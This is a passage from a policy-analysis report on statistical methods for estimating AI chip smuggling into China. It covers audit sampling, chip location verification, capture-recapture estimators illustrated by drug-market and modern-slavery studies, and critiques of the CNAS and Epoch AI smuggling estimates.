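However, those samples assume that chips go missing one at a time. Smugglers take whole servers and often whole orders, so checking ten chips at one site provides little more information than checking one. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of chips per site and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of chips at the same site. With ten chips per site and a ρ of 0.8, the design effect is 8.2, so the auditors would need to check about 4,000 chips at 400 sites, or 67 sites for each of the six BIS officers. That would be expensive, but not obviously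 out of proportion to a trade worth billions of dollars.

An audit could also measure the detection rate by checking whether each missing chip belonged to a case investigators already knew about. If 66 chips were missing and 17 came from known cases, the detection rate would be 26%, with an interval of about 15% to 36% before allowing for clustering. This measured rate would replace the rate borrowed from other crimes, which is the least certain input in estimates that scale up from known cases.

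The audit would miss some diversion. A chip sold to an American buyer who then smuggled it abroad would not be on the list of exports. Some owners would refuse entry, and auditors would have to decide whether to treat their chips as missing.

### Location verification as a measuring tool

Software could make parts of such an audit much cheaper. One method times how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A few well-placed servers can show that a chip is not in China, if the chip's identity is hard to forge.

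Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Cloud companies now required to use it will have to let it verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. Nvidia also plans to check customers' sites after delivery. It has not disclosed how it will enforce the rules or what the penalties will be, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

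Congress may go further and require location tracking for advanced AI chips, as the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would do. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) reports that in November 2026 senators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

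The 100,000 processors that Fleet Intelligence already covers are not a random sample, because customers have so far chosen whether to use it. A company that planned to resell its chips in China had a strong reason not to. Finding all 100,000 in place would therefore be weak evidence about the rest. A legal requirement covering every exported chip would remove most of that bias, although smugglers would still have a reason to disable the software.

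Inspectors would then investigate the chips that stop reporting. Suppose the software covers a million chips and 20,000 go silent in a year. Most may have broken down or lost their network connection. If inspectors visit 400 of the silent chips at random and can't find 60 of them, about 3,000 of the 20,000 are missing, or 0.3% of the million. Inspectors should also visit a few hundred of the chips that still report, because someone may have found a way to fake the signal.

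## Capture-recapture: inferring the unseen from repeated sightings

When a random audit is impossible, a second list of cases can sometimes take its place. If customs officers and journalists search for smugglers separately, the share of the journalists' cases that customs already knew about is an estimate of the share of all cases that customs knows about. Biologists call this method capture-recapture. They net some fish, mark and release them, then count how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. Researchers who apply it to lists of people usually call it multiple systems estimation. John Graunt estimated London's population in a similar way in 1661, according to *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021).

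### Two lists and their overlap

Let n1 and n2 be the numbers of cases on the two lists, m the number on both, and N the unknown total. If the first list contains the same share of the second list's cases as of all cases, then m / n2 = n1 / N, and so:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose customs has a list of 40 cases, journalists have a list of 30, and six cases are on both. Customs knew about six of the journalists' 30 cases, or 20%. If it also knew about 20% of all cases, the total would be 40 / 0.2 = 200. Together the lists contain 40 + 30 − 6 = 64 different cases, so 136 would be unknown and the detection rate would be 32%.

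The same numbers in a table make the reasoning easier to check:

| | On the journalists' list | Not on it |
|---|---|---|
| On the customs list | 6 | 34 |
| Not on the customs list | 24 | unknown |

Among the journalists' cases, customs found one for every four it missed. The formula assumes the same ratio among the cases that the journalists missed. Customs found 34 of those, so it would have missed 4 × 34 = 136 of them.

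The estimate of 200 is uncertain because it rests on only six shared cases. If 200 cases exist and the searches are independent, the overlap would average six, with a standard deviation of about two. An overlap of eight would have given an estimate of 150, and an overlap of four would have given 300. The relative error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the overlap, so analysts need about 100 shared cases to reduce it to 10%.

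### When the assumptions fail

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates deaths in Gaza, states the formula's four assumptions: the population does not change between the searches, analysts match records without error, the searches are independent, and every member has the same nonzero chance of capture. In each row of this table, the true total is 200 and the lists still contain 40 and 30 cases.

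| What happens | Cases on both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 6 | 200 |
| Customs and the journalists exchange tips | 12 | 100 |
| Customs watches ports while the journalists watch online sellers | 2 | 600 |
| Analysts fail to recognise two of the shared cases | 4 | 300 |
| Arrests close half of the shared cases before reporters reach them | 3 | 400 |

The formula assumes that customs and reporters found each shared case independently, so tips between them halve the estimated total. The 12 shared cases make it look as if customs knows about 40% of all cases, but some are on both lists only because a reporter phoned an officer.

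Prosecutors often withhold names, which makes sightings harder to match. The Supermicro indictment calls the buyer in Southeast Asia only "Company-1". Epoch AI concluded that Company-1 was probably not Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company under suspicion, because reporters had linked Megaspeed to different suppliers.

Arrests break the assumption of a stable population. *A continuous-time Markov chain framework for population size estimation from multi-list data* (2026) calls a list "absorbing" if it records people as they leave the population, as a death register does, and finds that such a list makes the estimate too high. A list of prosecutions is partly absorbing, since a smuggler in prison is unlikely to appear in next year's newspapers.

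Unequal chances of capture usually make the estimate too low instead, as they do with repeat border attempts. In the earlier example of careless and careful smugglers, two independent lists would contain about 55 names each and share about 25, nearly all of them careless smugglers. The formula gives 55 × 55 / 25, or about 120, when the true number is 200.

But only one of the lists has to be a random sample. If the second list is one, the share of it that also appears on the first list is a good estimate of the first list's coverage, no matter how biased the first list is. The random audit of exported chips would work this way, with the auditors' sample as the second list.

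### Counting people from repeat arrests

Police often have only one list, but the same people may appear on it more than once. Suppose that each person's arrests in a year follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, with an average of λ arrests per person. The chance of exactly one arrest is λe^(−λ), and the chance of exactly two is (λ²/2)e^(−λ). The second divided by the first is λ/2. If f1 people were arrested once and f2 twice, then:

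λ = 2 × f2 / f1

The chance that a person was never arrested is e^(−λ). If police arrested n different people in all, the total is:

N = n / (1 − e^(−λ))

Daniel Zelterman published this estimator in 1988. If police arrest 900 people once, 60 twice and five three times, n is 965 and λ is 120 / 900, or 0.133. The chance of at least one arrest is then 12.5%. Dividing 965 by 12.5% gives about 7,700 people, including about 6,800 whom police never arrested.

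Zelterman's formula leaves out the five people with three arrests when it calculates λ. *Estimation de la taille des marchés illicites* (Bouchard, Morselli and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Canadian government, explains that this is sensible because someone police have never arrested probably resembles a person with one arrest more than a person with several.

Anne Chao's formula gives almost the same answer here and makes the direction of the error clearer. It estimates the number of people never arrested as f1² / (2 × f2), which is 900² / 120 = 6,750, for a total of 7,715. If everyone has the same λ, this is the expected number. If λ varies from person to person, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the true number is at least as large, so Chao's estimate is a lower bound, apart from chance variation.

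The bound can be far below the true total. Suppose 1,000 street dealers average 0.5 arrests a year and 9,000 discreet ones average 0.02. In a year, police would arrest about 480 people once and 78 twice, and Chao's formula would give a total of about 2,050 dealers instead of the actual 10,000. Nearly all the repeat arrests come from the street dealers, so the estimate mostly reflects them.

Prison has the opposite effect. In the first example, suppose that half of the 60 people with two arrests had been in jail when they would have been arrested again. Police would then record 930 people with one arrest and 30 with two. Chao's total would double to about 15,400, although the number of offenders is the same.

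### Drug markets in Quebec

Of the researchers covered here, criminologists in Quebec have used repeat arrests the most, and their results show what the method can do and where it stops working. In *Risks of Arrest Across Drug Markets*, Bouchard and Tremblay (2005) used all 35,297 drug arrests that Quebec police reported from 1997 to 1999 to estimate the number of "susceptibles" among users and dealers of marijuana, cocaine, crack and heroin. Susceptibles are people who have not been arrested but share the characteristics of those who have.

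Dealers ran a much higher risk of arrest than users, and the gap was wider for more harmful drugs. But crack and heroin dealers ran a lower risk than cocaine or marijuana dealers, so arrest counts would understate the size of the crack and heroin trades relative to the other two.

In *A Capture–Recapture Model to Estimate the Size of Criminal Populations*, Bouchard (2007) applied Zelterman's formula to arrests of cannabis growers from 1998 to 2002 and estimated that about 45,000 growers were at risk of arrest in 2002. Hydroponic growers, who ran large and sophisticated sites, were less likely to be arrested than people with smaller operations. This is the same bias as in the careless and careful example, except that the careful group also produced more per site.

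*Estimating Risks of Arrest and Criminal Populations* (Bouchard et al., 2019), the most recent of these studies, covers amphetamine-type drugs. It lets the chance of arrest vary with age, gender and year of first arrest, which removes some of the bias from unequal risks. It estimates that the 4,989 people arrested were 12% of a population of 42,541, with an interval of 36,936 to 48,145. The interval allows for chance and those three characteristics, but not for differences missing from police records, such as whether a dealer sells on the street or to friends.

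All these figures are counts of people at risk of arrest. Converting them to tonnes takes several more steps, which the 2012 study sets out for cannabis. Bouchard estimated the number of sites by dividing the number of growers by the number who typically work at one site. He then multiplied that by the average number of plants per site, the yield per plant and the number of harvests a year, and arrived at 300 tonnes for Quebec in 2002. Police seized 31 tonnes, which would be an interdiction rate of about 10%. But if each of the five inputs has an independent error of 20%, the error in the tonnage is about 45%, not including any bias in the count of growers.

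The 2012 study also checked capture-recapture against another method. From arrests in Quebec, it estimated 14,303 methamphetamine sellers and 16,980 ecstasy sellers in Canada. Multiplying the number of users by a ratio of sellers to users gave ranges of 3,457 to 11,113 for methamphetamine and 17,897 to 57,525 for ecstasy. Both capture-recapture estimates fall outside the corresponding range, so Bouchard, Morselli and colleagues are generous in treating the comparison as partial confirmation.

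The same study could not reliably estimate the number of importers, exporters or producers, the people most like chip smugglers. Few such people exist, those whom police catch tend to go to prison for a long time, and hardly any were arrested twice. *The Québec Synthetic Drug Market*, a study by Chartrand and Thibault-Vézina for the provincial police, found that nobody had been charged more than once with producing synthetic drugs in over a decade.

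They avoided this problem by counting how often each person appeared in investigation files, whether or not police charged them. The people counted included chemists, suppliers of precursor chemicals, financiers and couriers. Using 45 files and three overlapping five-year periods, they estimated that between 770 and 1,288 people were involved in production. The approach suits export control, where investigators often learn of a broker long before they can prosecute. But detectives build files by following known contacts, so a person who appears in one file is more likely to appear in another, which lowers the estimate.

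The estimate of the number of laboratories had to use a detection rate from a study of marijuana. Adjusting that rate to 1.6%, 4.6% or 11% gave 156, 56 or 24 active laboratories, respectively.

### A third list can reveal dependence

With only two lists, an analyst cannot tell whether they share tips. A third list offers a partial check. Suppose customs, journalists and a foreign police force each keep a list of cases, with these results:

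| Lists on which a case appears | Cases |
|---|---|
| Customs only | 60 |
| Journalists only | 40 |
| Foreign police only | 50 |
| Customs and journalists | 20 |
| Customs and foreign police | 10 |
| Journalists and foreign police | 8 |
| All three | 4 |

The lists name 192 different cases. Using only the customs and journalists' lists, the two-list formula gives 94 × 72 / 24 = 282.

The foreign police list can be used to test that formula because its size is known. Of its 72 cases, customs knew 14, the journalists knew 12, and both knew four. The formula gives an estimate of 14 × 12 / 4 = 42 cases, which is too low, so customs and the journalists must be finding the same cases more often than two independent searches would.

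Analysts measure this excess with an odds ratio, which is (4 × 50) / (10 × 8) = 2.5 for the cases on the foreign police list. Two independent lists would give a ratio of 1. If the ratio is also 2.5 among the cases that the foreign police missed, then 20 × U / (60 × 40) = 2.5, where U is the number of cases on no list. This gives U = 300 and a total of 492 cases.

The correction introduces two problems. U is now proportional to the number of cases on all three lists, so it would be 150 if there were two such cases instead of four. The correction also assumes that customs and journalists share tips about as often in the cases the foreign police missed as in those they found. That assumption is wrong if journalists get most of their tips from joint investigations with the foreign police.

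### The dispute over modern slavery in the UK

The sharpest argument over how much these models can prove has concerned victims of forced labour and trafficking. The British government published an estimate by the statistician Bernard Silverman that the country had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims in 2013, as part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. *Modern slavery in the UK* (Bales, Hesketh and Silverman, 2015) explained the estimate to a wider audience.

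The version that critics have examined most closely uses five lists, from local authorities, charities, the police, other government bodies and the public. They contain 2,744 people, of whom 221 (8%) are on more than one list. A person can appear on these lists in 31 combinations, such as "police and charities only". The model estimates the number of people in each combination by multiplying a constant by one factor for each list in the combination and one for each pair of those lists that share more or fewer people than expected. The constant is the estimated number of people on no list. The model has no factors for groups of three or more lists.

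Silverman's method added a pair factor only if a statistical test supported it, and it kept six of the possible ten. The resulting total was 11,313. Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) fitted other models to the same data in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*.

| Model | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Six pair factors, chosen by tests | 11,313 | 9,889 to 13,063 |
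| All ten pair factors | 11,233 | 6,155 to 20,761 |
| Pair and triple factors, starting with all and dropping the least useful | 5,552 | 4,407 to 7,485 |

The first and last intervals do not overlap, although both come from standard ways of choosing a model. Whitehead and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets in which the true number of people on no list was 8,432. When they chose the pair factors by testing, as Silverman had, the average estimate was 12,193 and only 39% of the "95%" intervals contained the true number. When they included all ten pair factors, the average estimate was 8,807 and 94% of the intervals contained the true number. The published interval was therefore much too narrow, even if the rest of the model was right.

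Their second simulation included triple factors, and the true number was 648. Models without triple factors estimated 9,664 or more, and almost none of their intervals contained the true number. But Whitehead and colleagues took the 648 from a model fitted to the British data, and that model's estimate had an interval of 7 to 61,629, so the data hardly support that number either. The simulation shows that the method can fail badly, but it doesn't establish that the British estimate is badly wrong.

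Silverman (2019) had already reported in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* that a small proportion of possible models give rather different answers, and he proposed a Bayesian method that was more stable on the data he tried. Whitehead and colleagues objected that his method still rules out triple factors in advance. Several researchers who had made multiple systems estimates, including Bales, defended the general approach in a reply, *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2020).

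Binette and Steorts tested how robust the estimates were. With one version of the method, a very slight change in the threshold for including a pair factor widened the UK interval from 10,000–15,000 to 10,000–30,000. In smaller studies the models tended to agree with one another, but this did not show that their estimates were reliable. In New Orleans, only 12 of 185 people were on more than one list, which was too little overlap to measure dependence, so the models defaulted to treating the lists as independent.

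Whitehead and colleagues would stop estimating the hidden number and instead track the number of known victims. That avoids false precision, but the trend would still have to be corrected for enforcement effort, as with ivory seizures. The Rights Lab at the University of Nottingham, however, has since reviewed the options for Britain's Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner, and its researchers wrote in Policing Insight that the best methods are multiple systems estimation or some combination of sampling and careful surveys. They also said the UK needs a new estimate, partly because more offences now count as modern slavery.

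### Why overlap cannot settle the argument

Better model selection would not end the dispute, because every model needs an assumption about how the people on the lists relate to the people on none, and the overlap data cannot test it. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that two models can fit the observed lists identically and still give arbitrarily different totals.

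Customs and the journalists both found 6 cases, while 34 cases appear only on one list and 24 only on the other. Let k be the odds that customs finds a case the journalists also found, divided by the odds that it finds a case they missed. The number of cases on neither list is then k × 34 × 24 / 6, or 136k. If the lists are independent, k is 1 and the number is 136.

| k | Unknown cases | Total | Detection rate |
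|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68 | 132 | 48% |
| 1 | 136 | 200 | 32% |
| 2 | 272 | 336 | 19% |
| 4 | 544 | 608 | 11% |

All four rows reproduce the 6, 34 and 24 exactly. Collecting more cases of the same kind would make each row more precise but wouldn't show which one is right. An analyst has to find out how the two groups work, for example whether reporters rely on customs officers for leads.

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues did this with deaths in the Kosovo war. Four organisations had recorded 4,400 civilian deaths between March and June 1999. A standard model of all four lists gave a total of 16,941, with an interval of 5,304 to 28,579. The researchers thought they could defend the simpler assumption that the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch lists were independent. Both groups had interviewed refugees in much the same places, and neither had tried to include or exclude people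 who had spoken to the other.

The two lists had 1,528 and 685 names, with 108 in common. The two-list formula gives 1,528 × 685 / 108 = 9,691, with an interval of 8,074 to 11,308. The estimates under the two assumptions therefore differ by more than 7,000 deaths on the same data.

The researchers then asked how the total would change if the lists were not quite independent. Human Rights Watch had chosen some of its regions from reports of abuses, so a death on its list might also be more likely to reach the lawyers. The total rises to 10,534 with k at about 1.1 and to 12,942 with k at about 1.4. Reaching the standard model's figure would take a k of about 2. Such a range is more useful to a policymaker than a narrow interval that assumes independence. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise analysts to publish no estimate if they cannot justify any assumption for their data.

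### What counts as a recapture when goods are smuggled

Capture-recapture depends on detecting some of the same things more than once, but a shipment can be seized only once. Analysts therefore have to count something that can be detected again, such as smuggling networks or cases. Counting networks requires linking companies that change their names, and police may rarely catch the same people again, as with Quebec's drug producers. Cases are more practical because two organisations can learn of the same case without either of them stopping it.

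The organisations would first have to agree on what a case is. This uncertainty recurs in many chapters of *Estimating the Prevalence of Problem Drug Use in Europe*, a collection from the EU's drug-monitoring agency (EMCDDA), because treatment centres and police forces mean different things by "addict". With chips, one list might include any server an inspector could not find, while another included only proven deliveries to China. Low overlap between the lists would then partly reflect their different definitions.

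The number of cases is also a poor measure of the quantity diverted. For example, the lists from customs and journalists might include both large cases averaging 10,000 chips and small ones averaging 50.

| | Customs list | Journalists' list | On both | Estimated total | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cases | 15 | 12 | 5 | 36 | 22 |
| Small cases | 25 | 18 | 1 | 450 | 42 |
| All cases in one calculation | 40 | 30 | 6 | 200 | 64 |

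Separate estimates for small and large cases add up to 486 cases, although the estimate for small cases rests on a single match. These cases contain about 382,500 chips, nearly all of them in large cases. The known cases make up 13% of the estimated total but contain 222,100 chips, or 58% of the chips. Estimating all cases together gives a total of 200, and multiplying that by the average size of a known case would give about 694,000 chips, nearly double the better estimate.

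*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) addresses the same problem for shipwrecks. Its model jointly estimates the number of unrecorded incidents and the number of deaths in them, whereas most earlier work estimated only one kind of count. A similar model could treat the number of chips as a property of each case, but it would still need enough cases of every size to estimate how size affects the chance of discovery.

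### A trial on the known chip cases

Epoch AI compiled two lists of cases with quantities attached, one of chips leaving lawful supply chains and one of chips on sale in China. The first has 12 cases, the second has six, and five cases are on both. The formula gives an estimated total of 12 × 6 / 5 = 14.4 cases.

The two lists already name 13 different cases, so this would mean that only one or two have gone undetected, a detection rate of about 90%. Epoch AI estimates the rate at 10% to 80%.

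The result is an artefact of how the lists were compiled. The same researchers drew both lists from the same news reports and court documents. When a reporter interviewed a broker in China who described both how the chips arrived and who bought them, that one article put the case on both lists. The five shared cases are therefore single discoveries counted twice, which violates the assumption that the lists are independent.

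Small changes in how an analyst treats the cases make the result meaningless in other ways. The one case found only on the resale list comes from a Financial Times investigation, and Epoch AI cannot tell how many of its smuggled chips also belong to the alleged Supermicro scheme. If the two were the same case, the overlap would be six and the formula would give 12, the number already known. If the analyst instead dropped the five shared cases as duplicates, the lists would contain seven cases and one, with none in common, and the formula would divide by zero.

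Epoch AI did not use its lists this way, and its comparison of total quantities does not depend on the same case appearing twice.

### What separate government and company lists could do

Better lists may already exist in private. The Bureau of Industry and Security and the Justice Department have unannounced investigations. Nvidia and the server makers may learn of suspect buyers from their own site inspections, repair requests and customer records. Matching by serial number would be far more reliable than matching by company name, and a third party could compare the lists without showing either side the other's cases.

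Companies and investigators talk to each other, though, so each record should include who found the case first and whether a tip led the other side to it. Suppose the government has 40 cases and the companies have 30, with 12 in common, but the government learned of six of the 12 from the companies. The raw formula gives an estimated total of 100 cases. Removing those six from the government's list leaves it with 34 cases, six of them shared, and raises the estimate to 34 × 30 / 6 = 170. That is probably a little too high, because the government might have found some of the six on its own later.

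The records would have to predate any collaboration between agencies. Whitehead and colleagues warn that if governments used the method routinely, agencies would notice the gaps between their lists and start to cooperate, which would undermine the method. For export control, cooperation matters more than a good estimate. Agencies could have both if they saved a copy of each list on an agreed date, before comparing them.

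Even then there might be too few cases for a precise estimate. If 200 cases exist and each side knows of a fifth of them, the expected overlap is eight, and the error is about a third of the estimate before allowing for dependence between the lists. The lists would also miss any ring that neither side could find, such as one that buys through a trusted customer and supplies a single buyer in China.

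## Estimating smuggled AI chips from sellers and smuggling routes

Smuggled AI chips are unusual among diverted goods because dealers sell them openly. Selling them is not illegal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, so dealers advertise online and talk to reporters. Analysts can therefore count the dealers and multiply by the number of chips each sells. They then add chips that travel in bulk out of public view, mainly through cloud companies that buy servers for data centres in Southeast Asia and send some of the servers on to China.

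### The forecast of October 2023

Grunewald and Aird (2023) built the first version of this model before most of the trade existed. *AI chip smuggling into China* estimated how many chips smugglers could move in 2025 if they tried to smuggle at scale and governments took no new countermeasures. Smugglers might set up many shell companies that each buy a few chips from distributors, or run real cloud companies as fronts and buy in bulk from Nvidia or the server makers.

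| | Median for 2025 | 95% interval | Chance of more than 25,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell companies | 1,500 | 10 to 190,000 | 13% |
| Cloud fronts | 14,000 | 900 to 210,000 | 33% |
| Overall judgement | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 | about 20% |

The overall judgement is lower than the cloud estimate partly because the researchers suspected that smuggling is harder than it looks. They expected only hundreds of chips to reach China in 2023.

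Three weeks later Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist summarised the work in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). They thought a determined effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, and later gave the forecast for 2024 as a 50% chance of more than 12,500. In June 2025 they estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, 11 times the 12,500 in their forecast.

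The 2023 work did allow for a total that large. If its overall judgement follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), it gives about a 20% chance of more than 25,000 chips, matching the table, and about a 4% chance of 140,000 or more. Conditions also changed. Grunewald and Aird doubted that large-scale smuggling would start while China could lawfully buy the A800 and H800, which were nearly as good as the banned chips, but the United States banned both later that month.

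The forecast cannot be scored properly because nobody has measured the true total for 2024. The 140,000 figure is an estimate, and Grunewald helped make both that estimate and the forecast.

### The CNAS model, input by input

The June 2025 model keeps the two routes but describes the small-scale one by its sellers in China instead of its shell companies abroad. CNAS chose these ranges for 2024:

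| Input | Range | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers in China | 38 to 150 | Reporters found about 70, and the true number could be half or double that |
| Chips per seller per month | 17 to 1,000 | From the low end of news reports to the larger regular orders |
| Cloud companies acting as fronts | 1 to 10 | At most a quarter of about 40 mid-sized providers in four countries |
| Chips each front buys in a year | 10,000 to 100,000 | Larger orders would attract press coverage |
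| Share each front sends to China | 40% to 99% | A front may need to keep some chips to look like a real business |

The seller route multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Because both ranges are so wide, the natural midpoint is the geometric mean, the square root of the low end times the high end. For sellers that is √(38 × 150), or about 75. For monthly sales it is √(17 × 1,000), or about 130, which is 1,565 a year. The product is about 117,000 chips.

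The same method gives a 90% interval of 19,000 to 745,000 chips for the seller-based estimate if we treat the range for sellers as a 90% interval, as CNAS does, and the range for sales as a 95% interval, as Epoch AI does. Epoch AI lists 17,000 to 772,000 for the full CNAS model.

Uncertainty about sales per seller accounts for about 86% of that spread, measured as variance on the log scale. Even if reporters had counted the sellers exactly, the interval would still run from about 21,000 to 650,000. Order books from a few dealers would therefore improve the estimate much more than a better count of sellers.

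The sales range is also the most questionable input. CNAS calculated from news reports that the average seller handled about 200 chips a year, or roughly 17 a month, and this average became the bottom of the range. With 75 sellers, it gives a total of only 15,000 chips, and the model of the seller route gives about a 3% chance of a total that low.

CNAS had some reason to estimate a total above 15,000 chips. Reporters had described single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. If three of the 75 sellers made these deals, which total 9,200 chips, the other 72 would have to average about 80 chips a year to keep the total at 15,000. Yet The Wall Street Journal had found many sellers handling dozens of chips a month. CNAS also thought the press might have missed professional smugglers altogether. But it acknowledged that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders, which would mean the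 typical seller is smaller than the news suggests.

The total therefore depends on how many of the sellers are large. Suppose a small seller moves 30 chips a month and a large one moves 300. If 25 of the 75 sellers are large, the total is 108,000 chips a year. If only five are large, it is about 43,000. Reporters have not established which is closer to the truth, and the central figure of 1,565 chips a year is a midpoint between two guesses.

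### Cloud companies and the weight on each route

The midpoint estimate for cloud companies is about three fronts buying roughly 32,000 chips each, or 100,000 in total using unrounded figures. If they send 70% to China, that is 70,000 chips. The estimates range from 4,000 to 990,000.

In 75% of CNAS's simulation runs, only the seller route operates. In 20%, the cloud-front route operates too, and in the remaining 5%, CNAS uses random noise to represent other ways the model could be wrong. Including cloud fronts in a fifth of the runs is roughly enough to raise the median from 117,000 chips to the published 140,000. If every run had included both routes, the median would have been around 230,000.

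CNAS gave the seller route so much weight because public reporting had concentrated on it. But reporters can much more easily find dealers who advertise than a cloud company that hides its shipments, so the weight has the same selection bias as a list of detected cases. The largest allegations since then, against Supermicro staff and Megaspeed, involve bulk purchases by companies in Southeast Asia.

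CNAS's choice of countries probably left out some front companies as well. It counted providers in Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam but not Malaysia, although its own case study describes a broker who rented space in a Malaysian data centre to deceive Nvidia's inspectors. Megaspeed's data centres are also in Malaysia. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that about 50,000 of the at least 136,000 chips Megaspeed imported are unaccounted for. If all of those went to China, the diverted share is about 37%, slightly below the CNAS range.

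CNAS itself expected some overestimation, because it focused more on how smuggling could succeed than on how it could fail. It says the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips, but its model's median and interval imply only about a 60% chance that the number exceeds 100,000.

### How good the market evidence is

The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and reached 25. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores a month later and spoke to 11. An advertisement doesn't prove that a store has chips, and one dealer may run several stores. If only the 25 distributors that the Journal reached were genuine, the estimate from sellers would be 39,000 chips at the central sales rate.

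A capture-recapture estimate from the two newspapers' lists would probably be too low, since both searched for dealers who advertise.

Fist and Grunewald also searched three Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba, JD.com and Taobao, and checked the results by hand. They found 132 listings for banned chips, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Only some sellers on Baidu Tieba stated how much stock they had, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. Applying those averages to every listing gives 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or about 98,000 chips, in line with the 100,000 that CNAS reports for December 2024.

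That stock is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model. CNAS says that buyers in 2024 waited weeks, not months, for smuggled chips. If dealers kept four weeks of sales in hand, selling 140,000 chips a year would require a stock of about 11,000. An estimate of 100,000 chips in stock implies either that sales were far larger than CNAS estimated or, more plausibly, that most of the advertised chips were not in stock. A broker can advertise chips that a supplier has only promised, and several brokers can advertise the same chips.

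CNAS warns that some listings are probably fake or for counterfeits, and that large buyers would negotiate directly with suppliers. It treats the listings mainly as proof that a market exists, which seems right. One Chinese start-up founder guessed in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s, which adds a little support.

Even with better counts, the multiplication could overstate the number of chips because it counts sales, and a chip may pass from an importer to a wholesaler to a retailer before anyone uses it. If the counted dealers sell each chip an average of 1.5 times, 117,000 sales represent only 78,000 chips.

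### A billion dollars in one quarter

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of advanced Nvidia chips had entered China soon after the United States restricted the H20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025). *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a reprint of the story, reports that distributors in three provinces sold B200s, H100s and H200s over about three months. The reporters relied on sales contracts and people who knew about the deals.

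Contracts are better evidence than advertisements because they include quantities and prices, but a signed contract does not prove delivery. Converting dollars to chips requires a price per chip. Epoch AI's estimate of about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), implies a price of about $42,000 a chip. At $30,000 a chip, the same money would have bought 33,000 chips.

If dealers kept up that pace for a year, they would sell 96,000 chips, not far below CNAS's seller-based estimate for 2024. However, sales may have been unusually high while Chinese companies could not buy the H20, and the contracts may not cover every dealer.

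The investigation also reported that a single dealer, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million, or about 40% of the total. At Epoch AI's implied price, that is roughly 9,600 chips in a quarter, or 38,000 a year, more than three times the 12,000 at the top of the CNAS range.

### Extending the model to 2025

Aqib Zakaria extended the CNAS estimate by a year in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Epoch AI dates the article to April 2025, but it must have appeared in the spring of 2026 because Zakaria discusses the Supermicro charges of March 2026.

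Zakaria used CNAS's estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and ran a new simulation for 2025 that accounted for the H20 ban, more powerful chips and the Financial Times report. The median was 312,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 176,000 to 565,000. The median had been 240,000 before the Supermicro charges led Zakaria to raise the lower limit on smuggling.

Raising the lower limit makes sense because the total cannot be smaller than what smugglers are known to have moved. But a newly discovered case does not by itself mean that more chips were smuggled. If the earlier estimate already allowed for undetected schemes of that size, the discovery should mostly have shifted chips from the undetected part of the total to the detected part. The large rise in the median suggests that the earlier inputs gave large schemes too little weight.

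Zakaria's total for the two years, 452,000 H100e, has an interval of 193,500 to 1.345 million. These figures are the sums of the yearly medians, lower ends and upper ends. Adding the ends is correct only if the errors in the two years move together exactly; otherwise the interval for the sum is narrower. Adding medians also gives too low a result when the distributions have long right tails. Epoch AI's attempt to combine the same models' chip counts shows both effects:

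| Chips smuggled, 2024 and 2025 | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the yearly figures | 352,000 | 140,000 to 1.16 million |
| Epoch AI's combination | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1.01 million |

Zakaria counted each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS model's 2024 median estimate as one H100. Epoch AI reads the model as including many older A100s, so it puts the median at 103,000 H100 equivalents.

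ChinaTalk checked its estimate of the total computing power available to China, about 2.8 million H100e, against a separate calculation of what Chinese AI companies would need, and the two nearly agreed. This agreement is very weak evidence about smuggling, because smuggled chips make up only 16% of the total. Without them, the total would be about 2.35 million, well within the estimate's interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

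### Epoch AI's resale estimate

Epoch AI also starts from the number of sellers and sales per seller. It keeps the CNAS range of sellers for 2024 and widens it to between 20 and 200 for 2025, because fewer reporters counted them that year. For the period of the H20 ban, it raises the upper limit on sales per seller to 40,000 chips a year to allow for dealers as large as Gate of the Era.

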